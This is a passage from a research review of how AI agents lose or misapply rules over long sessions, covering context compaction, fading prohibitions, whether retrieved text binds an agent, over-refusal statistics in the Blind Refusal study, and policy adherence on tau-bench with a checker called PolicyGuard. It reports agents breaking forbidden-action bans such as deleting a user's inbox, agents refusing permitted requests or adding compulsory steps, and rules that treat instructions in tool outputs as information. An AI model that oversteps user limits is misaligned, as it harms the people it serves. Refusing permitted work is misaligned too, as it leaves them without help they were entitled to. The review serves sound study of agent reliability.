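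Some developers now train models to write better summaries. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained summary writing together with the task, which improved scores on coding tasks, and the training of the open model GLM-5.2 included their method. But the reward in such training usually depends on whether the whole task succeeded, so it measures the quality of each summary only indirectly, as *RECAP* (2026) points out. If breaking a limit doesn't lower the reward, training does little to teach the model to include that limit in its summaries.

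### ConPact

Wang and colleagues call an instruction like Yue's a side constraint, because it governs how the agent may do a task rather than the task's goal. For a test called ConPact, they wrote 15 side constraints, including drafting emails without sending them, staying out of a confidential folder and using metric units. They inserted each one into the first user message of 150 long transcripts, then compacted the transcripts using several methods. GPT-5.4 judged whether the constraint was still there afterward.

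On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. The table shows the percentage for each method and type of transcript.

| Method | Agents using tools | Online research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes less important words) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
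| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The 17% matches the plain average of all 24 results. That average isn't very meaningful because it includes two methods that don't write summaries, one of which could hardly keep anything from the first message. Summaries by open models kept 9% on average, and those by GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%, although its transcripts were more than twice as long.

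The chat results are also somewhat artificial because each transcript joins about 128 separate conversations. A model could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as expired, even though the instruction began "For the rest of this session". But the research transcripts are continuous, and the open models kept at most 20% of the constraints in those.

Retention was much higher in shorter sessions. In the tool-use transcripts, the best retention was around 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the transcripts got longer. Retention also depended on where a constraint appeared. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last, probably because the request for a summary comes right after the last message.

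Strict wording helped less. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised the same model's retention from 24% to 38%, adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36%, and adding both raised it to 37%. Repeating a constraint up to about ten times also helped, but repeating it 30 times added little more.

The researchers also gave gpt-oss-120b a situation in which the constraint applied and asked it to choose between two actions. It chose the right one about half the time when it had never seen the constraint. After compaction, it was right 57–88% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini's summaries and 48–61% of the time with the other methods. When the constraint came directly after the summary, it was right 94–100% of the time.

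The model was right only 59–71% of the time even when it had the whole transcript, with no compaction and the constraint at the top. So for this model, 100,000 tokens of other text were enough to weaken the instruction a great deal.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is a separate list of lasting instructions. A small model, Qwen3.5 9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any such instruction to the list, which the program adds after every summary. The list kept 90–95% of the constraints, and the share of correct choices rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Telling the summarising model to preserve every standing constraint did much less. On the chat transcripts, it raised retention from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3.

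As described, the list has no step for removing an instruction that the user has withdrawn. If Yue had approved the deletions, a later summary could have left out her approval while the list kept the ban. The agent would then have asked her again, which is a much smaller problem than deleting her inbox.

### Frontier models on realistic tasks

Salle and colleagues tested larger models on longer tasks. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild an existing program under three rules: it must not copy the original, it must not use the internet, and it must write an original implementation. The prompt for the summary includes an explicit instruction to state constraints that should persist.

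The first summary was missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules. That average rose to 1.93 by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Compacting earlier, and so more often, barely affected the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a developer who looked only at the scores wouldn't notice that the rules were missing.

Across all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries were missing 2.73 rules on average, GPT-5.4's 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.51. At the lowest threshold in the study, Opus compacted about five times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times, so the later averages come mostly from the models that lose more rules and probably exaggerate the upward trend.

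Some of the trend is probably real, because a summary can't restore a rule that the previous summary left out. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put 20 project decisions into a long conversation, such as deploying only to EU regions. Of these, 91% remained after one round of compaction, 62% after two, and 46% after three. The model kept working confidently and broke rules that compaction had removed.

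For a more typical picture, Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. A model extracted 269 constraints that were still in force when compaction happened, and 81% of them survived. The losses depended heavily on the type of constraint:

| Type | Example | Dropped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show this warning under that condition. | 6.2 |
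| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases. | 35.9 |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch this file. | 36.8 |

The summaries dropped limits and working instructions about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. With a second, stricter judge model, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but the broad pattern was the same. Salle and colleagues say the descriptions survive more often because an agent can rediscover a feature by reading the code it has already written, while an instruction like "don't touch this file" exists only in the conversation.

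### Why one study found 17% and the other 81%

The results differ partly because the studies counted different kinds of constraints. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, which are retained most often, while ConPact excluded the goal of the task by design. Retention in SWE-chat was about 64% for process instructions and scope exclusions alone.

The choice of summarising model probably explains much of the remaining difference between the SWE-chat and ConPact results. The SWE-chat sessions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while small open models and two methods without summaries lower the ConPact average. The position of constraints also matters, since ConPact put every constraint at the start, whereas real users give instructions throughout a session.

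Besides ConPact's artificial transcripts, Wang and colleagues tested 126 constraints that programmers had written in real bug reports and feature requests, using transcripts of agents that had worked under those constraints. No method kept more than 28.6% of them, so the artificial transcripts don't seem to be the main reason constraints are lost.

For someone using a strong current model, 81% is therefore a better estimate than 17%. If the instruction is a limit, 64% is more accurate, and that is far too low for a rule about payments.

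Agents that lose a rule don't always break it, though. In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. In SWE-chat, they broke 7 of 24 dropped rules and 26 of 137 kept ones, not counting rules that never came up again. Both differences could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 also committed most of its ProgramBench violations before the first compaction, when the rules were still in context. The violation rate was much higher in the inbox experiment, presumably because an agent choosing emails to delete is always one step away from deleting them.

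### Prohibitions that fade without compaction

Rules can also lose their effect while still in the context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a software fault to investigate. Early on, each model read a policy file with eight formatting rules, three requiring something in every reply and five banning something. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long incident report, and a program checked it against the rules.

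Results for each rule exist for only four models. The table shows the percentage of reports from two of them that followed each rule.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 | Mistral Large 3, turn 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 | Qwen 3.5, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with an audit tag | 100 | 100 | 47 | 33 |
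| No bullet points | 73 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 53 | 100 | 93 |
| No headers | 100 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| No first person | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |
| No "however" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist is too broad. Compliance with the bullet-point prohibition fell steeply in both models, and compliance with the code-block prohibition fell steeply in one, but compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed high. Qwen usually left out the required audit tag, even at turn 5. A third model, Gemma 4 31B, followed almost every rule throughout.

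But some prohibitions are easy to follow by accident. *StateWise* (2026) reports that replies written without any rules complied with a ban on a particular word 94–95% of the time, and with most other kinds of rule less than 5%. The perfect scores for "however" may therefore be weak evidence that models keep prohibitions. The prohibitions that failed were against things that models tend to do. A ban on refunds is probably closer to the bullet-point rule, because customers keep asking for refunds.

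One possible reason requirements last longer than prohibitions is that following them leaves a visible reminder. A model that has put the incident number in its last ten replies can copy it into the next one, but a reply without bullet points contains no sign that bullet points are banned. Gamage accepts that this may help, but thinks the main cause is that the policy gets less of the model's attention as other text accumulates. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

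It does offer some evidence for each. The fourth model, Nemotron, included the incident number in 37% of its reports at turn 5 and 100% at turn 25. Gamage argues that if reminders alone explained compliance, it would have been high from the start. But a habit that builds up as the model copies its own replies would produce this kind of rise.

The amount of text also matters. When Gamage added 20 unrelated tool descriptions, about 10,000 tokens, compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 fell from 73% to 50% in Mistral and from 60% to 10% in Qwen. The number of earlier replies was the same, so a lack of reminders can't easily explain the drop.

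Models may also copy their own earlier violations. Once one reply contains bullet points, the next is more likely to have them, so some of the apparent fading could be the model repeating an early mistake. A good test would be to replace the earlier replies with ones that follow every rule and see whether the decline disappears, but Gamage leaves this for later work.

A prohibition can also fail because it names what it forbids. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), telling a model not to use a word made that word more likely in 27% of the failures, compared with 13% of the successes. This effect might explain why some prohibitions fail immediately, but not why they fail more often later in a session.

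A model may break a rule it has not forgotten. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models accurately restated constraints while violating them. Asking an agent to repeat its rules is therefore a poor check on whether it will follow them.

Models still have trouble following instructions through long conversations. *ComplexIF* (2026) reports that frontier models do almost perfectly on single-turn instruction-following tests but far worse when users add several constraints over a conversation. In *SEQUOR* (2026), accuracy fell by 27% on average between the first and last turns when users added or replaced rules at random points.

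Gamage recommends restating the rules at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral. Compliance with the bullet-point rule falls to 50% at roughly those points, and 50% is a very low standard for a security rule. With the extra tools, Qwen's compliance had already fallen to 10% by turn 5. Restating rules more often seems sensible, but none of the experiment's three conditions tested it.

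### Putting the rule back after compaction

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) has the clearest comparison of what happens with and without a rule. Chen gave seven models a rule, then a long stretch of ordinary work, then a request that the rule forbids. In one case, the company bans email to outsiders and the user asks the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. A program checked what the agent did in 189 runs per condition.

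| Policy | Runs in which the agent broke it (%) |
|---|---|
| In full view | 0 |
| Compacted | 30 |
| Never given | 47 |
| Compacted, then pinned | 0 |

Pinning a rule means keeping it outside the text that the program compacts and adding it back word for word after each compaction. Without pinning, compaction cancelled nearly two thirds of the policy's effect. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5.

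Whether a summary keeps the rule seems to affect whether agents follow it. Chen had three models judge whether the rule had survived in 81 of the summaries. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 cases where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 cases where it had not.

Chen also gave agents summaries written by other models. On company rules, GLM-5.1 failed 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that the summarising model causes the failures rather than the agent, but the agent also matters, since failure rates with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% for Claude to 93% for DeepSeek.

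Five of the nine rules were ordinary company policies, such as a $100 spending limit. The other four were norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the company policies and by only 6 points for the others. An airline's refund rule belongs with the company policies, since refusing late refunds isn't a norm that models tend to follow without being told.

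The 30% figure is probably high for normal use, because Chen forced the summaries to be very short. With a budget of 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke 7% of them. With 15 words, 23% survived and agents broke 28%.

Pinning added only about 47 tokens and didn't make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90% when the policy was in view but not pinned. The perfect result may not last in longer sessions, because Chen's agents made only one decision after compaction. The inbox agent, which kept working after its one reminder, deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

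### Does this apply to policies that an agent looks up?

Most of these results concern instructions from a user. An agent usually receives a retrieved policy as the output of a tool, and Chen tested whether the source of a rule matters, using three models and the five company rules. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it came from the agent's stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in the system message, which the program didn't compact. Retrieved rules are therefore at risk too, though the test is probably too small to show that they are safer than a user's instructions.

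Retrieved rules have the advantage that the agent can look them up again. Yue's instruction existed only in the conversation, but an airline manual is still available after compaction. But the agent has to realise that it needs the manual. A summary such as "refund policy checked" might discourage it from looking, while "read sections 4.2 and 11.3 before each refund" would prompt it to look.

Retrieved rules can also be lost before any summarising happens, because some programs delete old tool outputs first. The version that Salle and colleagues tested kept about 40,000 tokens of recent outputs and replaced older ones with a note that it had cleared them. A policy that the agent read at the start of a long session would be among the first outputs deleted.

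Wang and colleagues' list wouldn't help here, because the model that writes it takes instructions only from the user's messages. A developer could have the model take rules from retrieved passages too, but it would then have to work out which of those rules bind the agent.

None of these studies reports whether a rule that survives also keeps its exceptions. ConPact's judge accepts shortened versions, so it might well count "Agents must not refund a ticket after departure" as a surviving rule even if the exception for cancelled flights was missing. The pinned text should therefore quote the whole provision, including exceptions from other sections, and give the section numbers.

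An airline can't pin its entire manual without filling up the context again, but it could pin the few rules that limit payments and other actions that are hard to undo. The program could then retrieve the full text of the relevant rule just before each such action, which would put the rule close to the decision, where it worked best in ConPact. For a condition as simple as a manager's approval, the payment tool can block any payment that lacks it. The delete tool in the inbox experiment had no such check.

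## Deciding whether a retrieved rule binds the agent

An agent can have a rule word for word, with all its exceptions, and still not know whether it has to follow it. Suppose the airline's refund agent is a piece of software, and its search returns these four passages:

| Source | Text | What it is | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline's manual | Agents must not refund a ticket after departure. | An order to the agent | Obey it |
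| The ticket conditions | Passengers must claim a refund within 30 days. | A duty of the passenger | Tell the passenger about the deadline |
| A trade magazine | Agents must refund late tickets within a day. | A report of a rival airline's rule | Nothing, unless someone asks about the rival |
| An old audit | Agents must offer a voucher first. | A report of a rule that may have lapsed | Check the current manual |

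Labelling who each rule applies to, as LexDeMod does for leases, separates the passenger's deadline from the agent's duties. It doesn't help with the magazine or the audit, because the rules there also apply to "agents".

### Norms and statements about norms

In *Norm and Action* (1963), von Wright pointed out that the same sentence can either issue a rule or report that one exists. When an airline writes "Agents must offer a voucher first" in its manual, it creates a duty, and the sentence is neither true nor false. An auditor who writes the same words is describing the airline's rules, and the description is false if the airline no longer has that rule. A rough test is whether "That's not true" would be a sensible reply.

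A rule that binds the agent and one that doesn't can have identical wording, so the agent has to rely on who wrote the rule and where it appears. A search step that returns only the sentence removes that information. Each passage should therefore come with its issuer, its document and whether it is still in force.

Even a genuine order binds only those its issuer has authority over. If the search had returned the rival's own manual instead of the magazine, the passage would be a real norm, but it would be addressed to the rival's agents and not to this one.

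The distinction also matters when a search finds nothing. "The manual contains no ban on refunding baggage fees" is a statement about norms, and it may be true, but it doesn't mean that the airline has permitted refunds. An agent that reports the absence of a ban as the airline's permission turns a weak permission into a strong one.

An agent can mistakenly obey a rule that somebody only quoted, for example by paying late refunds after reading that a rival allows them. It can also make the opposite mistake and treat a binding rule as mere information. Such an agent might correctly tell a passenger that "airline policy prohibits refunds after departure" and then issue the refund anyway.

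### When a document can give orders

Companies that develop models have written their own answers to this problem. The most detailed is in OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by source. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, instructions from the developer who built the application, instructions from the user, and default guidelines. A model's own messages, quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model must treat any instructions in them as information.

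On this scheme, a refund manual that arrives through a search tool has no authority until someone who has authority delegates it to the manual. A developer can do this explicitly, for instance by writing "Follow the refund rules that the manual search returns." Users can also do it implicitly. When someone asks a coding assistant to add a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to follow the instructions in the project's README and AGENTS files, which tell people and software how to work on the code.

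For less obvious cases, the model has to use judgement:

- It ignores instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task.
- It follows those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk.
- It asks first if the user may have intended an instruction but following it could do serious harm.
- Otherwise, it makes its best guess and states the assumption prominently in its answer.

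The agent should also consider how much the user knows about the text and how much control they have over it. An AGENTS file in the project's folder deserves more trust than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

One of OpenAI's examples illustrates both of the errors above, obeying text that has no authority and ignoring text that does. A shop's developer tells the assistant that it can't offer free shipping. The developer also pastes in a customer's preferences and tells the assistant to follow them on style but ignore anything that would change the substance of its answers. The preferences ask the assistant to end each reply by thanking the customer for shopping there, and to grant any shipping discount the customer wants. The right response refuses free shipping, because the preferences have no authority over substance, and includes the thanks,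 because the developer told the assistant to follow them on style.

A document can have authority over some matters and not others. It presumably can't have more authority than the person who passed it on. A passenger who uploads a page saying "agents must refund late tickets" can't use it to override the airline's instructions, because the passenger couldn't override them directly.

If a compaction summary counts as the model's own writing, then under the rule about a model's own messages, a user's ban that remains only in the summary loses its authority. OpenAI can't have intended this, and a developer can avoid it by pinning the ban and marking it as the user's.

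OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions an updated chain of command, the ranking that decides which instructions prevail. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. The Spec therefore probably treats documents and tool results much as it did before.

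The main addition to OpenAI's Model Spec on this subject is a section on using context, which covers memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that preferences a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. The model should also keep what a user said separate from what it has inferred, and should not treat a one-off request as a standing preference. In one example, an agent that pays invoices automatically asks before paying one with changed bank details. The agent still has permission to pay invoices, but it can no longer be sure that the permission covers this one.

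Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. Claude should act on instructions from its principals (Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users) and treat instructions in anything else it reads, such as documents, search results and tool outputs, as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should consider them when working out what its principals want, rather than simply carry them out.

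Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in the new version that its models don't yet fully match it, as KIberblick notes.

### How many rules could an assistant obey?

Many of the rules in a company's rulebook may not apply to an agent that is given the whole rulebook. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) extracted 1,003 duties from 11 public documents, including the Model Spec, Claude's constitution, financial regulations and laws on AI transparency. Three models from different companies then voted on whether an AI assistant could obey or breach each duty in a single response or tool call. This criterion excludes duties that a firm, a committee or a record-keeping system has to carry out. A majority voted to keep 489 duties, fewer than half, and all three models agreed on 309.

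A human expert then judged 60 of the duties without knowing how the models had voted.

| Type of document | Duties | Kept (%) | Kept, and the expert agreed | Rejected, but the expert would have kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' specifications | 572 | 68.0 | 17 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Financial conduct rules | 181 | 25.4 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Analytical guidance for banks | 163 | 16.0 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
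| AI-transparency laws and a usage policy | 87 | 32.3 (laws only) | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| All | 1,003 | 48.8 | 23 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The expert agreed with the models on 42 of the 60 duties, or 70%. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so 489 may be close to the right total even though many individual verdicts are wrong. Only one expert reviewed the duties, so it is unclear how far a second would have agreed with the first.

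Grammar was a poor guide to which rules bind an assistant. Of the 30 passages the expert classified by form, ten were descriptions, and five of those still bound an AI system. Another 15 were phrased as obligations, and four of those did not bind one. An AI company's specification often describes how its assistant behaves, and the assistant can violate such a description even if it doesn't contain the word "must". The models rejected many duties stated this way, treating binding rules as information.

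The transparency laws show the reverse problem. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Rhodes and Singer expected 60–90% of this article's duties to pass, but only 39% did, because the duty falls on the provider even though the system makes the disclosure. An agent that reads the article could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to do. The provider should therefore turn its duty into an instruction to the agent, such as "Tell every customer at the start that you are an AI."

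Testing whether an assistant could obey a rule also doesn't show whether the rule binds it. GPT-4o can obey or breach most of Claude's constitution, but Anthropic has no authority over GPT-4o. Some rules that do bind an agent, such as a limit of three emails to a customer per week, would fail the test because no single response can break them. The 489 is best read as a count of rules that someone could sensibly address to an assistant.

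The expert found that 53 of the 56 extracted rules with a source passage stated the duty faithfully, but some of these had lost a qualifying clause. One was about instructions from other AI agents, and the missing clause said that the assistant need not follow them and should use context to decide. Without that clause, a rule about when to obey other agents could easily read as an order to obey them.

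### Do models comply with these rules?

Rhodes and Singer wrote four test prompts for each of 397 rules, ranging from a plain request to one that pressed the model to break the rule. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the responses. On the strictest rules in their own companies' documents, GPT-4o broke the rule in 58 of 160 responses (36%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3 of 87, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none of 88. The abstract gives a higher failure rate for GPT-4o on these rules, 70.7%, because it counts a rule as failed if any of its prompts produced a violation.

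Much of the gap comes from the documents. The two Claude models broke about 19% of the strict rules when tested on the Model Spec, which was harder for every model than the constitution. On a matched set of prompts, GPT-5.5 had a violation rate of 32%, against 42% for the older GPT-4o. The measured rates also depend on the judge. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o's violation rate was 35% with Claude as the judge, 22.5% with a Google model and 42.5% with an OpenAI model. The ranking of the models hardly changed between judges, so it is more reliable than any single percentage.

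GPT-4o scored 0.71 out of 1 on the companies' specifications, but only 0.49 on financial conduct rules and 0.46 on transparency laws. The two lower-scoring groups are also the documents where the expert most often thought that a rule the models had retained did not bind an AI. Some of the violations may therefore not be real, and the lower scores may not mean that models neglect rules written for firms.

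The models also seem to have received only the test prompts, without the rules. The scores therefore measure how far a model already behaves as a rule requires, not whether it recognises that a retrieved rule applies to it.

### Rules that bind the user

A model can also give too much weight to a rule that binds only the person it is helping. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a language model to draft 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. Some of the rules were fair and served as a comparison. Others were made by a body that had no right to make them, were unjust or absurd, or were applied unfairly. In a further group, the rule was valid but the user had a good reason to break it. The rules came from governments, employers, landlords, schools and others.

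The researchers collected responses from 18 model configurations, and GPT-5.4 classified them. Models gave usable help in 24.6% of the 19,430 responses about defective rules or justified exceptions, and in 4.2% of those about fair rules. In the first group, they declined 59.6% of the time even when the request needed no dangerous knowledge.

The GPT-5.4 models helped with 8–11% of the requests, and Grok 4 helped with 58%. Grok 4 also helped people evade a third of the fair rules, so its higher rate came mostly from being more permissive rather than from telling the rules apart better. Models helped most often when the rule-maker lacked authority (32.9%) and least often when a valid rule had a justified exception (22.7%).

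"Refusal" here includes replies that offered sympathy, general information or legal routes without helping the user break the rule. The researchers deliberately wrote requests that such advice couldn't satisfy, but a tenant facing a discriminatory policy may be better off making a good complaint than evading the policy. The judge marked about 70% of the unhelpful replies as mentioning some harm separate from the rule, such as legal trouble for the user. In the remaining unhelpful replies, about 23% of all responses, a model declined without naming any such harm. The true share is probably higher, because human reviewers found that the judge marked these harms too often.

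The study therefore doesn't show that models treat every stated rule as binding, since they would then have helped as rarely when the rule was unjust as when it was fair. By the judge's count, which was again too high, they also discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in more than half of the replies. A better test would keep the request the same and change only the rule's status, for instance by adding that the landlord withdrew it last year. A model that still declined would be reacting to the rule's wording, not to whether it was still in force.

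The results suggest that models often treat rules meant for other people as partly binding on themselves. A housing association's ban on clotheslines, for example, binds the resident, and the Model Spec doesn't make an assistant responsible for upholding it. Under the October 2025 version, the assistant must not take on the goal of enforcing laws or morality, and should refuse only when its own instructions require it. But those instructions limit help with illegal acts, so a refusal is easier to justify when the rule is a law.

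A refund policy still binds the airline's agent even if the agent considers it unfair. The models in the study had no instructions from an employer, and the rules were aimed at the users. OpenAI wants its models to follow the chain of command even when some people disagree with the result, partly because it doesn't want to decide moral questions for everyone by training models to choose which instructions to obey. The agent can still tell a passenger that the policy seems harsh and explain how to appeal to a supervisor.

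## Acting on a written policy

A chatbot that misreads a refund rule gives a passenger wrong information, but an agent can act on the mistake by cancelling the booking, paying money the airline doesn't owe, or refusing a request it should have granted.

### From a clause to a tool call

An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions in other software, such as one that looks up a booking and one that cancels it. The best-known tests of such agents use an invented airline policy. Its cancellation rule lets the agent cancel a booking if the customer made it within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. To apply this rule, the agent has to:

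1. Find the clause. It must still be in the agent's context, and it must be addressed to the agent.
2. Check the conditions. The agent looks up the booking and asks for the reason. It shouldn't take the customer's word for anything that the records show.
3. Get confirmation. Before any change, this policy requires the agent to list the details and wait for an explicit "yes".
4. Act or decline. If the customer has already flown part of the trip, the agent must decline and pass the case to a person.

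At these steps, errors about deontic force appear in what the agent does or fails to do. The last column of the table matters because many tests score an agent mainly on the records it leaves.

| Error | Example | Do the final records show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | The agent cancels an uninsured economy ticket from last month because the customer insists. | Yes |
| Omitted duty | It cancels an eligible booking without asking for confirmation. | No |
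| Needless refusal | It refuses to cancel a business ticket because the customer has no insurance. | Yes |
| Optional step treated as compulsory | It must ask whether the customer wants insurance, but it won't book the flight until they buy it. | Only if the customer gives up or buys the insurance |

### The τ-bench family

The airline policy comes from *τ-bench* ("tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark designed to test customer service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a policy and a set of tools. At the end of the conversation, a program compares the database with the state in which a correct agent would have left it.

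Yao and colleagues also introduced a reliability measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. With four attempts per task, pass^4 is the share of tasks that the agent got right every time. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

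An airline needs this kind of measure, since an agent that follows the refund policy three times out of four will still pay many refunds it shouldn't. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench partly because errors can build up over a long conversation.

Newer models do better but are still unreliable. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) ran GPT-5.4 four times on each of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the second version of τ-bench. The model succeeded in 64% of attempts, and it succeeded in all four attempts on 46% of tasks (pass^4). If every attempt had an independent 64% chance of success, pass^4 would be 17%. The model therefore succeeds nearly every time on some tasks and fails nearly every time on others.

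The third version, τ³-bench, has 375 tasks about airlines, retail, telecoms and banking, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026).

Checking that the final database is correct can miss a required step that the model skipped. Kang and colleagues found that, on tasks that required a change to a booking, GPT-5.4 made 34% of its changes without first doing a required lookup. The figure was 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

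### PolicyGuard

Kang and colleagues' remedy, PolicyGuard, puts a second model between the agent and its tools. Lookups go through unchecked. When the agent tries to change something, the second model uses the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool to decide whether to allow the call. If it blocks the call, it returns a message listing what is missing, for instance that the agent hasn't asked about insurance. In the main test, the same model served as both agent and checker.

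The table gives pass^4 in percent, without and with PolicyGuard.

| Agent | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks where it should decline | 26 tasks where it should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46 → 58 | 75 → 100 | 19 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 → 78 | 96 → 100 | 50 → 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 → 60 | 75 → 100 | 23 → 23 |

The gains of 6 to 12 points amount to three to six tasks. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, all of the gains were correct refusals. GPT-5.4 handled only five of the 26 legitimate requests correctly every time, with or without the checker. PolicyGuard gained one task out of 114 in each of the retail and telecom domains.

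A simpler checker can make things worse. ToolGuard, an earlier system, uses ordinary code to check the tool call without access to the conversation. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose to 100% on tasks where the model should decline, but fell from 50% to 19% on the others. Of the 43 requirements Kang and colleagues counted in the airline policy, 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. For example, the call that cancels a booking doesn't include the customer's "yes". When the researchers ran a version of their own checker without the conversation, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change.

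GPT-5.4's score rose by 4 points when it was asked to review its own calls with the same policy and checklist, compared with 12 points with the separate checker. The difference between the two gains is four tasks, which is only weak evidence for using a separate checker.

GPT-5.4 also wrote the checklist, and it made some of the extraction errors that other models make with laws. The researchers compared the checklist's 48 items with the policy by hand. The checklist left out a ban on changing cabin class after the customer has flown part of the trip. It also turned a statement about how long refunds take into a requirement that the agent tell the customer this before acting.

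Such additions do little harm if the checker can compare them with the policy. In another test, the researchers removed the policy and had the checker block any call that failed an item on the list. The checker then blocked 60% of calls instead of 44%, and the single-attempt success rate on the action tasks fell from 44% to 29%. Some of that drop probably comes from treating optional steps as compulsory.

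PolicyGuard checks only tool calls that change something, so an agent can still promise a refund that the policy forbids. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline money by making such a promise, without changing a booking.

### When the policy has two readings

An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) found 15 places in the τ²-bench airline policy, and two in the retail policy, where a competent agent could justify more than one action. Those in the airline policy affect seven of the 50 airline tasks.

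In two of the seven tasks, the answer key included a certificate to compensate a customer for a delayed flight, but no booking change or cancellation. Under the policy, if the customer wants to change or cancel the booking, the agent "can offer a certificate as a gesture" after making the change. GPT-5 mostly treated the change as a precondition, and it failed all eight attempts. In one attempt, it changed the flights and then issued a certificate for exactly the expected $150, but it scored zero because the answer key didn't include the flight change.

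Cao treats this as a dispute about the word "after", but the verb matters too. "Can offer" gives permission, so an agent that offers no certificate breaks no rule on either reading of "after". The answer key wrongly treated the offer as a duty. The benchmark's maintainers have since removed the certificate from both answers.

Another pair of tasks depends on how two rules combine. Customers with a basic economy ticket can't change their flights, but they can upgrade to a better cabin. Under the answer key, they could upgrade first and then change their flights in one task but not in the other. In τ³-bench, the maintainers kept both answers and rewrote the customers, so that one asks for the upgrade and the other refuses it. They left the policy as it was, so the next task with an undecided customer will raise the same question. Cao suggests adding a sentence to the policy that tells agents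 not to propose the upgrade as a workaround unless the customer asks for it.

GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of attempts at the seven affected tasks and 64.5% of attempts at the rest. For the other two models, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3, the gap was about five points. Cao takes this as evidence that the tasks are ambiguous rather than hard, since difficulty should lower the strongest model's success rate the least, but the argument is fairly weak because it rests on only seven tasks.

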